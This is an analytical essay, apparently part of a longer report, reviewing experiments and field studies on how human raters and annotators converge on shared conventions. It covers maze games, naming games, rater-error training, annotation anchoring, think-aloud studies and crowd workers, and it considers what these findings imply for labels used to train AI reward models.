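People who need a shared vocabulary for a task tend to settle on one quickly, often without discussing it. Researchers have observed this in games where they control who meets whom. Other experiments, from research on how managers rate employees, test how training affects ratings. None of these experiments used raters of chatbot answers, but they isolate two pressures those raters also face, contact with other raters and instruction from supervisors.

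### Communities in a maze

Garrod and Anderson (1987) studied pairs of people who played a computer game in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. Both players saw the same maze, but each saw only their own position, goal and closed gates. A player's gates opened when their partner moved onto a switch point that only the first player could see, so the two had to keep describing places in the maze to each other. They described a place by picking out a shape, tracing a route, counting along a line of boxes, or giving coordinates such as "two, four".

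Ordinary words could be misunderstood. At first, players used "row" for horizontal, vertical and even diagonal lines, but each pair tended to settle on one meaning. Players explicitly negotiated a scheme in only 27% of the dialogues, usually after something had gone wrong, and the scheme they chose matched just 59% of their later descriptions. Garrod and Anderson proposed a simpler mechanism, in which people phrase their next description by the same rules they needed to understand the last one they heard.

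In *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, Garrod and Doherty (1994) tested whether a usage could spread beyond a pair. Some players kept the same partner for nine maze games. Ten others formed a community and played each game with a new partner from within it. The community began with less matching than the fixed pairs, but by the third game partners' descriptions matched almost perfectly, and coordinates had become the shared scheme. By then, members had met fewer than half of the others on average. A third set of players also changed partners but did not share a common pool, and their matching did not increase. Many of the partners in this third set had played only one game before, while everyone in the community had similar practice, so practice may explain part of the difference. The community might also have converged because its members had all found the best way to describe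 a maze.

Healey (1997), in *Expertise or Expert-ese?*, separated the effect of practice from the effect of group membership. He divided 48 students at two Edinburgh colleges into groups of eight without telling them that the groups existed. Everyone played five rounds of a paper version of the maze task, each time with a new partner from their own group. In the sixth round, half of the 24 pairs were made up of people from different groups. Although all the players had practised equally by then, the mixed pairs had to clarify or rephrase 51% of their descriptions, compared with 21% for pairs from a single group. The mixed pairs also went back to the concrete descriptions of shapes that beginners used.

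The mixed pairs, however, made no more errors than the others and completed about as many items. The difference was visible in the questions they asked, such as "counting from the top or the bottom?", but not in their output. A rater who marks an answer as harmful has no partner to ask such a question, so two pools can use the label differently without anyone noticing.

A familiar word can take on a narrower meaning among people who have never met, both in the maze and in a rater pool. But the maze players talked throughout and their whole purpose was to be understood, while most raters judge alone. For a usage to spread through a pool in this way, raters would have to pick it up from reviewers' corrections, group training or a shared chat room.

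### Naming faces and grouping shapes

Who interacts with whom affects whether a group settles on one convention or several. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online, showed everyone in a game the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. In each round, the software paired players and gave them 20 seconds to type a name. A match earned each of them $0.50 and a mismatch cost each $0.25. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but not what anyone else typed or how many people were playing.

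The researchers varied only who could meet whom. In some games, each player could meet just four others, either neighbours on a ring or people linked at random, and in the rest, anyone could meet anyone. Players with four possible partners matched sooner than those who could meet anyone, but their groups split into local clusters that used different names. The most popular name never exceeded 45% of a group, and its average share was 30% on the ring and 33% in the random networks. When anyone could meet anyone, the most popular name ended up with an average share of 96%. In the games of this kind with 24 players, it passed 60% by round 12 and became universal between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also settled on a single name when anyone could meet anyone.

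These results come from 13 games, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast between the networks is large. This suggests that a project that rotates reviewers through the whole pool is more likely to develop one convention, while fixed teams with their own reviewers may develop several. Comparing teams would reveal several conventions as disagreement, but it would not reveal a single shared convention, because agreement would be high.

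The face had no correct name, so players could match 100% of the time without anyone becoming more accurate. The task also resembles rating less than the maze does, because players invented a name for one object, whereas raters decide which objects a given word covers.

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) studied a task closer to that decision in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*. Their 1,480 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, worked with a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no natural boundaries. In each round, a "speaker" saw three shapes and typed a label of up to six characters for one of them. A "hearer" saw the same three in a different order and had to pick the one the speaker had labeled. Both players earned 10 cents if the hearer picked correctly and lost a cent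 if not. Because no player saw the same shape twice, anyone who reused a label had to decide which other shapes it covered.

The researchers ran 80 separate pairs and 15 groups of each of four sizes (6, 8, 24 and 50 people). Independent pairs shared only 6% of their labels, while independent groups of 50 shared 50% and also divided the series of shapes in similar places. Larger groups heard more labels, but a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people separately. These common labels had enough initial users to spread in a large group, but even "crab" often failed to catch on in a pair.

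This is evidence that a large rater pool will not drift to an eccentric usage by itself. The labels that many people think of independently are the closest thing in this experiment to ordinary meaning, and larger groups tended to adopt them. If the same holds for "harmful", a pool of thousands should be less likely to drift than a team of six.

A determined minority could reverse the result. In six further games with 24 people, the researchers trained 37% of the players to promote rare labels, including "sumo" for the shapes that others called "crab". The groups adopted the planted labels every time, and independent groups shared 58% of their labels, compared with 35% in ordinary groups of that size. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that their findings could help make social media moderation more consistent, but the "sumo" games show that whoever trained the most persistent moderators could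 also produce that consistency.

Reviewers usually make up less than 37% of the people on a project, but they have more power than the raters they correct. The game did not test whether greater power could compensate for smaller numbers, since all players had the same power over one another's pay.

### Training against rating errors

Organisational psychologists have studied the effect of instruction more directly. When managers rate employees, they often show leniency (scoring everyone too highly) and halo (letting a general impression influence every separate score). From the 1940s onwards, trainers explained these errors and told raters to avoid them, and the ratings changed. In one three-day workshop in the 1970s, raters practised on videotapes and received feedback, and they still made fewer of these errors six months later.

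Trainers assumed that ratings with fewer such errors were more accurate, but only three published studies had measured accuracy before 1981, according to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990). Two were by Walter Borman. In the first, from 1975, training reduced halo but had no clear effect on how closely raters' scores tracked the correct ones. The second, *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), used a longer workshop and had raters watch actors perform two jobs from scripts. Training again did not improve accuracy.

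In the third, an experiment published in 1980, John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that training raters against halo and leniency could lower their accuracy. To explain this, Bernardin and a colleague later argued that warning people about leniency teaches them to give low scores, and warning them about halo teaches them to give one person a spread of scores. Trainees can follow both rules without watching the employee any more closely. The purpose of the training was also obvious, so some trainees may have given the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted.

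Teaching raters to avoid halo and leniency can make their scores less accurate. Suppose a manager deserves 6, 6, 5 and 6 out of 7 on four qualities. A careless rater gives four sixes and is off by an average of 0.25 points. A rater who has learned to avoid halo and leniency gives 6, 4, 5 and 3. These scores have a lower average and vary more, so they look better on the old measures of leniency and halo, but they are off by an average of 1.25 points. Good managers are often good at several things, and the training penalised raters for reporting this.

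Training does not usually lower accuracy, however. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) summarised Borman's studies and an earlier experiment of her own as showing virtually no effect on accuracy. Stamoulis expected error training to harm raters whose standards were already sound, but his experiment did not show the predicted pattern in accuracy. There is better evidence that training can change the pattern of ratings without making them more accurate. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's raters gave firmer verdicts than the other's. This possible convention would be an example of that effect if the company had taught its raters how decisive their scores should look.

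### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters what good ratings are based on instead of what bad ratings look like. Trainees discuss what each quality means and which behaviour deserves a high, middling or low score. They then rate practice examples, and the trainer tells them the correct scores and the reasons.

Pulakos tested a version of this on 144 students, who watched videotapes of managers talking with a problem employee. She randomly assigned the students to six groups of 24. A third of the students learned common standards for judging the managers, such as what separates a 7 from a 5 or a 2. Another third learned to notice and count particular actions without judging them good or bad. The rest spent the same hour and a half on a role-play exercise. Within each third, half the students then rated the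 managers' effectiveness on seven-point scales, and half reported how often each action had occurred. The trained students practised on two of the eight tapes, and everyone's results came from the other six.

Students who rated effectiveness were most accurate after learning the common standards, less accurate after training in counting, and least accurate without training. For students who reported how often things happened, only the training in counting helped. Learning a shared idea of good management did not make them better at noticing what the managers did, even though their practice feedback had included the correct counts. Students also agreed with one another more when their training matched their task, so agreement and accuracy rose together in this experiment.

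How much this shows depends on how the researchers scored accuracy. The "true scores" for effectiveness came from Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), for which 14 experts carefully rated the performers on tape. Their average became the true score, and Borman justified this by their very high agreement, a median of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pulakos compared students with the true scores in two ways:

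- Differential accuracy is the correlation between a student's scores for the six managers and their true scores on one quality. It is high if the student puts the managers in the right order with roughly the right spacing.
- Distance is the average gap between the student's scores and the true ones. It also picks up a student who is too harsh or too generous overall.

If six managers have true scores from 2 to 7 and a student rates each of them one point too low, the correlation between the ratings and the true scores is perfect, but the distance between them is one point. Likewise, testing raters of chatbot answers by correlation alone would not show that the whole pool had become stricter about everything.

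Both measures treat accuracy as agreement with the experts, who could agree with one another because they share a convention. Feedback during training came from the same true scores as the final test, so a student who picked up the experts' peculiarities along with their insight would have improved on both measures. Pulakos had better reason to trust her experts than most rating projects do, because actors had performed from scripts written to show particular levels of effectiveness. Her counts of behaviour were more trustworthy still, since whether an action occurred twice is a matter of fact, and all ten experts agreed on 76% of the items.

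Bernardin and Buckley wanted trainers to concentrate on "idiosyncratic" raters, meaning those whose standards were "not in accord with organizational norms". Under that definition, any departure from the organisation's view is a fault. Stamoulis tested whether these raters gain most from frame-of-reference training. The training improved accuracy and reliability, but he did not find the larger gain in accuracy that the theory predicted for idiosyncratic raters.

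Calibration with gold items works much like frame-of-reference training. In Coyne's extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment, so a rise in accuracy on the gold items is a success. But if raters are supposed to supply evidence that the designers lack, the same rise may mean that the evidence has become less useful.

### When everyone starts from the same suggestion

Raters can also converge because they start from the same draft. Linguists who label the grammar of sentences often have people correct a program's first attempt. In a 1993 study by Mitchell Marcus and colleagues, annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they labelled parts of speech from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The corrected labels were also of higher quality.

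Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, suspected that part of this came from anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a value already seen. Their five annotators were MIT students with two months of training and several more of practice. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, the researchers randomly assigned the five to different jobs. One labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed that work. A third corrected the output of a program called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. None of the reviewers knew where their draft had come from, and they had to act on a mark beside every word, which discouraged them from approving the draft without looking.

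The researchers then scored both programs against each of the three finished sets of labels. The figures give the percentage of words for which a program found both the right grammatical relation and the right word to attach it to:

| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| People's own labels, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
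| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs were equally good by the human standard, but each appeared clearly better when the answer key had started as its own output. Each also appeared better when the key had started as the other program's output, because the programs shared some habits that reviewers did not correct.

To compare quality, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. Where the human-based labels differed from the corrected Turbo output, the judges preferred the human-based ones in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label. Against corrected RBG output, they preferred the human-based ones in 57% to 61% of cases. Most of the harm came from suggestions that only one program had made. When both programs made the same suggestion and a reviewer approved it, the judges were almost evenly divided on two of the three types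 of label and preferred the human version 58% of the time on the third.

The judges belonged to the same group of five, who had spent months labelling similar essays and settling disagreements in weekly meetings. They may have preferred the human-based labels partly because those followed the group's habits. An outside linguist could have checked this. But the bias in the table doesn't depend on the judges, since it appears in the programs' scores.

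The two studies had different results on label quality. Labels made from scratch may have come out ahead in the 2016 study because Berzak and colleagues had a second person review them, which Marcus and colleagues did not do in 1993. Neither experiment showed agreement rising while accuracy fell on the same labels. The 1993 study found a rise in agreement, and the 2016 study found the bias that could produce one. Some of the rise may also be legitimate, because correcting a good draft leaves fewer chances for slips. Agreement can also rise without a shared draft. When Berzak and colleagues had two people label sentences independently and gave each a separate reviewer, agreement on parts of speech went from 94.8% to 95.7%.

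A project that shows its raters an AI system's proposed verdict would create the same situation. Its agreement figures would partly measure how often raters accept the proposal, and tests against the resulting labels would overstate the quality of an AI trained on them.

### From the laboratory to a rater pool

The group experiments show that shared usage can form without a plan and differ from group to group, and the anchoring experiments show that expert judgments can shift towards a common starting point. It is still uncertain how strongly either happens in commercial rating. Names for a face and labels for invented shapes have no earlier meaning to hold people back, but "harmful" has an ordinary meaning that raters keep hearing outside work. The closest parallel is "row" in the maze game, but those players had no reason to care which meaning the group adopted, while a rater may care a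 good deal about whether it is right to call a correct dose harmful.

Students who trained for an hour and a half could ignore the lesson without penalty. Paid raters may spend weeks under the same reviewers and lose the work if they resist, so conventions could become more firmly established among them. But they may see thousands of varied answers, some of which would show them that a rule is bad.

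A direct test would randomly divide new raters into two pools with identical guidelines but different reviewers. Reviewers in one pool would correct raters who accepted an answer that names a dose, while reviewers in the other would correct raters who marked an answer as harmful only because it names one. All the raters, along with a comparison group from outside the pools, would judge the same answers before training and again some weeks later. If the two pools' judgments diverged while agreement within each pool rose, the reviewers would be the likely cause. If both pools' judgments stayed close to the comparison group's, the ordinary meaning of "harmful" would have influenced the raters more than the corrections did.

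None of these experiments had raters judge again outside the project, with no reviewer. Doing so would show whether they had come to see doses differently or had only learned what to answer at work. The finished labels look the same in both cases, which is one reason researchers have asked essay raters to think aloud.

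## Observation of raters at work

A label doesn't record how the rater got from the written rule to the verdict. Researchers have tried to find this out by watching coders, collecting their complaints and asking them to think aloud as they work. Most of the people they studied coded records, marked essays or tagged tweets. None rated chatbot answers, but they had the same problem of applying a short rule to many varied cases.

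### Why written rules need unwritten ones

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, described a basic difficulty in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), which is that coders' answers can depend on what they already know about the setting. He and his colleagues wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA chose which applicants to treat, so two graduate students filled in a coding sheet for each of the clinic's case folders, which were often incomplete. Suppose the sheet has a question about whether a psychiatrist interviewed the applicant, and the folder holds an appointment slip but no notes. A coder who knows that the clinic's staff often skip their notes will write "yes", while one who doesn't may write "no record".

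Garfinkel found that the coders relied on such knowledge throughout. They read an "et cetera" into the instructions to cover cases nobody had listed, made exceptions that the instructions didn't mention, and let small mismatches pass. When the researchers tried to stop them, the coders became unsure what the instructions meant. Adding more rules would not have solved this, because the coders would have needed more unwritten judgments to apply them.

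Garfinkel was troubled that the coders used their assumptions about how the clinic worked to produce data that was supposed to show how the clinic worked. A rater who must mark "harmful" answers faces a similar problem when an answer quotes the dose from a medicine's leaflet and the guidelines mention only "dangerous advice about drugs". The rater has to decide what the rule is for, and will probably rely on a guess about what the people running the project want.

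Coders can also produce agreement deliberately. Julius Roth's article *Hired Hand Research* (1966) includes an insider's account of a project in which observers recorded interactions between patients as numbers on code sheets. A question mark meant that the observer couldn't hear what was going on. As the work grew more tedious, more and more sheets came back with question marks.

As a safeguard, the project checked inter-rater reliability every two months. The coders hated these checks because they thought the categories were arbitrary and knew their own coding was unreliable. They therefore agreed among themselves to reach a coefficient of 0.70 on checking days, which kept the research going. Roth thought this was an inevitable result of giving large amounts of dull work to hired hands who have no say in the design and no stake in the findings, and he did not consider it unethical.

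The coders' 0.70 reflected only the days when they knew someone was checking. Hiding gold items among ordinary ones, or auditing finished batches without warning, makes this trick much harder, but it also extends the pressure to agree from one day in sixty to every day. Roth's coders could return to their own habits after the check, so their arrangement was a pretence rather than a convention. Raters who never know which items will be checked have more reason to adopt the reviewers' reading permanently.

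### Four essay raters thinking aloud

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied raters who marked the written part of the Special Test of English Proficiency. The Australian government used the test to help decide whether asylum seekers already in the country could stay, and more than 12,000 people took it over two years. Lumley chose four consistently reliable raters from the 65 who were accredited. Each had taught English as a second language for at least ten years and had worked on the test for at least two.

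The raters gave each text separate scores from 0 to 5 for task fulfilment, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organisation, and grammar. They marked 24 texts normally and then another 24 while thinking aloud. Lumley had picked texts whose original scores fit the test's statistical model poorly, because he expected these to reveal the difficulties of rating. Even so, correlations between pairs of raters' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

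Most of the time the raters seemed to follow the scale. They read a text, scored the four categories in turn and sometimes looked back over the pattern of scores. Of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring, 89% were about features named in the scale. The problems arose when a text didn't fit the scale's descriptions, and the raters dealt with them in three different ways.

One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but some argued that they deserved to win it. Their answers were clear but irrelevant, and the scale combined relevance and clarity in one category without explaining how to score a text that had one but not the other. Rater 1 gave two of these texts a 1, the lowest score available to a text with any comprehensible English, but remarked that this "seems rather harsh actually". Rater 2 gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, apparently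 because the second was longer. Rater 3 saw no relevance problem in either text, and Rater 4 saw one only in the second.

The trainers had anticipated questions of relevance and urged tolerance. Rater 2 read out the advice in her notes that a text was acceptable if it had something to do with the topic. She then called the decision "a real value judgement" and marked the candidate down. So a gap in the rules does not automatically produce a convention. Four experienced raters with the same training handled this one in different ways, and because they worked alone, none of them found out what the others had done.

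A second difficulty was length, which the scale didn't mention. Rater 3 felt that one very short text could not deserve a 4, even though it fitted the description of a 4. "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four," she said. She considered lowering the score for cohesion, gave a 3 for grammar that she called "actually quite good", and finally took a point off presentation because of a couple of spelling mistakes. Anyone who later used those scores would have concluded that the candidate was weak in grammar and spelling, because the data had no place to record that the rater's actual objection was to the text's length.

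The third case comes closest to a shared convention. Under cohesion and organisation, raters were supposed to judge how well a text held together. Three of the four commented on missing connecting words, such as conjunctions, although the scale did not list their absence as a fault. Rater 3 did so even for a text whose ideas she said flowed well from sentence to sentence. Lumley attributes these comments to the raters feeling obliged to justify every score. Missing connecting words are easier to point to than much of what makes a text coherent.

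The same pressure may affect raters of chatbot answers, who often have to defend their verdicts to a reviewer or, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, justify them in a sentence or two. "It has no disclaimer" is easier to defend than "it seems careless". If raters come to prefer reasons they can point to, they will gradually judge answers by visible features instead of the quality named in the guidelines, and a reward model can easily detect those features.

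Lumley concluded that raters form an impression of a text first and then use the scale's wording to justify a score. On this view, training teaches them which interpretations the institution accepts and how to express a personal reaction in its terms. Their scores can then be reliable without validly describing the writing. His evidence for this process is strong, since the raters can be heard struggling with it on the recordings. But he deliberately chose difficult texts and recorded only four raters, so the study can't show how often raters reach ordinary scores this way.

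### Whether agreement requires shallow reading

Lumley was contributing to an old dispute about what raters give up to be reliable. In 1984 Davida Charney, a researcher on writing, argued that raters of essays agree only when they read quickly and superficially, so high agreement would be a sign that they weren't reading properly. She held that training, peer pressure, monitoring and speed all increase agreement, while thoughtful reading reduces it because thoughtful readers notice different things.

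Brian Huot tested part of this in 1993 by having experienced and novice raters think aloud. According to Gardiner's *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (2004), the experienced raters were much more likely to hold back their judgment until they had finished an essay, and they worked from a more coherent strategy, while the novices improvised. Huot had feared that scoring procedures would reduce reading to "a set of negotiated principles", but the variety of the raters' reactions and the range of topics they discussed reassured him. Nine years later, Lumley thought that Huot's original fear had been closer to the truth.

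A larger set of recordings mostly supports Huot. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* (Wolfe, 2005) drew on a one-week project in which 60 raters scored about 6,500 stories by American tenth-graders. Wolfe divided the raters into thirds by how well their scores agreed with other people's and took 12 at random from each third. All 36 then thought aloud while rating the same 24 essays.

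| Average per rater | High agreement | Middle | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts given before the end of an essay | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Personal, non-evaluative comments | 23 | 27 | 26 |
| Evaluative comments in the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |

The raters who agreed most almost never announced a score early, and they reacted personally to the stories about as often as the others. Neither finding fits the idea that they were hasty, disengaged readers. But Wolfe, reporting on this research in 1997, also found that high-agreement raters read more quickly and more narrowly, which is closer to what Charney expected.

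Wolfe takes the use of the rubric's vocabulary, in the last row of the table, as a sign that raters have absorbed the rubric. If Lumley is right, it could equally mean that they have learned how to phrase a decision they reached in some other way. The recordings don't show which explanation is correct. They also can't show that patient reading causes agreement, because Wolfe sorted raters by their agreement instead of changing how they read.

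Gardiner's own experiment suggests that raters can hold back a verdict without keeping an open mind. During a live scoring session of a statewide writing test in Georgia, he added essays whose first half contained either many errors or few. The raters didn't know which essays were his. Their impression from the first half rarely changed, even when the quality of the writing changed later. In a separate laboratory study, raters who scored portfolios of three essays weighed the essays fairly evenly, so the effect depends on how the work is set up.

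Experiments of this kind also reveal influences that raters don't report. Gardiner describes a 1984 study by Bennett Rafoth and Donald Rubin in which mechanical errors lowered the scores raters gave, even though the raters had been explicitly told to disregard them. In another study from the same year, raters were sometimes wrong about which features had influenced them. A rater of chatbot answers might likewise say they preferred an answer for its accuracy when its length or confident tone had determined their choice.

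The two sides disagreed about how much care raters take, but careful raters can share a convention too. If Charney was right, fast work favours rules that raters can apply at a glance, such as looking for a disclaimer. But if Huot was right, slower and more experienced raters are likely to apply the pool's reading of "helpful" more consistently. Extra time would then make them more attentive without bringing that reading closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

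### Raters who settle a score together

Some examination systems require raters to discuss their disagreements. In Denmark, two raters mark each script alone and then meet to decide on a joint score. Lindhardsen (2020), in *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment*, recorded ten pairs of experienced raters as each pair agreed on scores for 15 English essays. Some raters talked more than their partners, but both members of a pair took a real part in the decisions and believed the final scores were as accurate as possible.

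Such confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. An earlier study by Robert Johnson and colleagues (2005), which Lindhardsen reviews, compared joint scores with those of an expert committee. The joint scores were about as close to the experts' scores as a simple average of the two original scores was, and slightly closer on content and organisation. They also matched one partner's original score more often than the other's, which could mean that one rater dominated or the other deferred, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

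Discussion seems to change what raters attend to. In a 2018 study, Lindhardsen found that comments were spread more evenly over the official criteria in the joint sessions than when the same raters worked alone. She took this to mean that the partners were weeding out each other's idiosyncrasies. But a partner can only object to a habit they don't share, so if both raters mark every mention of a dose as harmful, neither will question it.

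### Crowd workers and their clients

Data work for AI adds a more direct pressure, because clients can refuse to pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they can do this by rejecting the finished work. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine American workers on the site for about 45 minutes each. The workers shared their screens and explained their decisions as they tagged tweets that might contain hate speech against women.

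Several of them described following definitions that they did not accept. One woman said that clients usually put their own rules on hate speech in the instructions. Asked whether she thought the content was always hate speech, she said, "No, but uh, you follow the rules." A younger man said that being subjective was "a big no-no" because many clients refuse to pay for work they consider subjective. Another woman said that clients weren't looking for her opinion and wanted their data sorted by their guidelines.

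These workers kept their private meaning of hate speech but used a separate working meaning when money depended on it, as Lewis's account of convention would lead one to expect. This bears on whether raters come to see doses differently or only learn what to answer at work. At least some of these workers had only learned what to answer.

One interviewee had apparently carried a working definition from one job to another. She said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to assume that true hate speech should include an explicit or implicit call to violence, or at least go beyond being politically incorrect. She was applying that assumption to a new client's tweets. If this is common, a convention can persist after the project that produced it ends, and a new client's labels can reflect a rule that appears nowhere in its guidelines. Two rater pools that recruit the same experienced workers may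 then be less independent than they look.

Not everyone complied. The woman who spoke of following the rules also said she sometimes stood her ground and got into trouble for it. A man in his sixties with a long record on the site felt his standing gave him some power to take his own view, and he left tasks that conflicted with his values. Such people reduce the pressure towards a single usage while they stay, but when they leave a task, the client never sees the labels they would have given, and the remaining workers appear to agree more.

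The workers had more room for their own judgment when instructions were less detailed. One man said that if a task said only "annotate hate speech", he would use his own idea of it, but if it came with a definition, he would follow that. The woman with the assumption about violence said she would normally write to the client when instructions were vague, because clients who gave too little guidance had later rejected her work. Others searched for telling keywords or looked up slang in an online dictionary. Of these methods, only asking the client would reliably show them what the client meant.

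In a separate part of the study, 109 other workers labelled 140 tweets with no such conversation and no corrections. Although they all had the same instructions, their agreement was barely above chance, at about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second round with more detailed categories and examples raised it only to 0.16. Low agreement is not surprising, since the tweets were difficult and lacked context. But people who receive a page of instructions and no feedback don't necessarily develop shared conventions, and the training, orientation sessions and shared notes that Lumley's essay raters had may explain the difference between the two groups.

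Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that workers who scored higher on "moral integrity", a questionnaire measure of how far people act on their principles, agreed less with the researchers' expert labels (correlation −0.61). They suggest that accurate work required people to suppress their own values. A simpler explanation is that these workers tagged more tweets as hateful. The experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets to be harmless, so anyone who over-tagged would score badly, whatever their reason. The interviews are better evidence that workers set their views aside, but they covered only nine volunteers, so they can't show what share of workers do so.

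The interviewers took some of their questions from *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, a 2020 study by Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang that examined the same issue further up the chain of command. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did fieldwork at two companies that label images for computer vision, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. The workers there seldom decided what a category meant. Clients set the categories to suit their products, and their interpretation of an image prevailed when a worker's differed. Managers passed the categories down, and the annotators mostly treated this order of authority as natural.

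Some of what looks like a convention that raters developed among themselves may be a client's preference that reached them through several intermediaries. On Coyne's extension model, in which raters apply the designers' judgment, that would be the system working as intended. It becomes a convention nobody chose when a manager misreads the client, or when a reviewer turns a remark about one item into a general rule. Interviews with annotators alone would probably not reveal the difference, because the instruction looks the same to them either way.

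Workers also learn from each other. Mary Gray and colleagues showed in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016) that crowd workers, whom clients tend to imagine as isolated, help one another through their own networks. They share information about which tasks pay well and which clients are trustworthy, and they help with each other's administrative work. Advice about what a client rejects could easily spread the same way, so a pool of workers could adopt a rule without a reviewer ever correcting most of them.

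Workers who have read the same tip no longer judge independently, which violates an assumption of the usual statistics. Gray and colleagues documented the networks, but they did not trace a tip from a message to a set of labels. That would require dated messages and dated labels from the same project. Researchers could then check whether verdicts on one kind of item shifted after the advice circulated, and whether they shifted only among the workers who had read it. They could also train one reward model on the labels from before the shift and another on those from after it. None of the studies of raters at work went that far, so they can show how a shared rule might enter the data but not how strongly it would affect a model.

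## What developers' guidelines and reports reveal

Developers know what rule they meant raters to follow and what the trained model learned from the labels, so their guidelines and papers are good evidence about both. They are weaker evidence about the raters' reasons, which the researchers often had to guess.

### Defined uses and ordinary meanings

OpenAI published the instructions that raters used for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful output there as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task, which is close to the word's everyday meaning. Their definition of "harmless" departs further from everyday use. It includes damage to equipment and harm to "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing", which few people would consider when judging a chatbot's answer, but it counts sexual or violent content against an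 answer only if the user didn't ask for it. "Truthful" has a special sense too, since a summary should use only information from the text it summarises, and even a correct fact from elsewhere would break that rule. The researchers clearly intended these departures, since they wrote them down.

These instructions classify "bad real-world advice" as harmful, so naming a correct dose isn't harmful in itself. But they also list medical advice as a high-stakes domain, and only outside such domains could raters prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless. A rater who felt uneasy about a dose could therefore mark the answer down and cite a written rule. If reviewers upheld that decision a few times, raters could begin to follow a ban on doses that nobody at OpenAI had written.

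Ouyang and colleagues also changed the raters' priorities between training and evaluation. Raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled data for the reward model, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. The evaluation instructions therefore reverse the priorities the reward model was trained on and shouldn't be read as a description of it.

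Early in the project, raters also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class or is inappropriate for a customer assistant. The new questions are easier to answer but measure something different. For example, a swear word may be inappropriate from a customer assistant without harming anyone.

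Google has published a much longer manual for the people who rate its search results. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), the current edition is 182 pages long, Google had about 16,000 raters in 2023, and it expects raters to take a test on the guidelines before they start. Their ratings measure the quality of search results and supply some of the data that Google's systems learn from. In one common task, called a side-by-side test, raters compare the current results with those from a planned improvement, much as chatbot raters compare two answers.

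In the manual *General Guidelines* (2025), "page quality" means how well a page achieves its purpose. An encyclopedia page isn't necessarily higher quality than a page of jokes, and even an error message can be of the highest quality, though few people would ordinarily describe one that way. Raters use a separate scale, Needs Met, for how well a result serves the person searching, so an excellent page can fail on that scale because it answers the wrong question. Most people would probably combine these judgments and call a result good or bad.

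Google tells raters to set aside their opinions, religious beliefs and political views and to represent the cultural standards of their locale. This resembles Coyne's evidence model, in which raters supply information that the designers lack. But raters must also follow the manual's instructions and examples, which a Google employee said in 2015 "reflect what Google thinks search users want". If local people would disagree with an example, the rater has to choose whether to follow the manual or represent their view.

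Because Google publishes its revisions, outsiders can see the definitions change. Rijo reports that in March 2024 significant factual inaccuracies became a sign of an untrustworthy page. Since January 2025, raters have also been able to give the lowest rating to content that was made with automated tools and adds little value. A page could therefore receive a lower rating after a revision even if its text had not changed. Someone who had only the ratings might mistake the announced change for drift among the raters.

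### Summaries that copied their source

An early OpenAI project shows how ratings can depart from what researchers intended. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters at Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, guided by written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. The resulting models, which the researchers called "smart copiers", took passages from the source instead of condensing it.

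Raters preferred the trained model's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the source did even better, beating the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had supplied its training labels. A high win rate shows that the model has learned what the raters reward, but not whether they reward the right thing.

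The researchers suspected that raters were relying on rules of thumb. A copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy, whereas checking a paraphrase may require rereading the whole article. Each rater could have found this shortcut without learning it from the others, because they all had the same task and the same reason to save effort, like the ESP players who typed the most obvious words.

The preference may not have been entirely a mistake. OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely in its next summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). These raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked the comparisons themselves. News stories usually open with the main facts, so their first sentences can make a decent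 summary.

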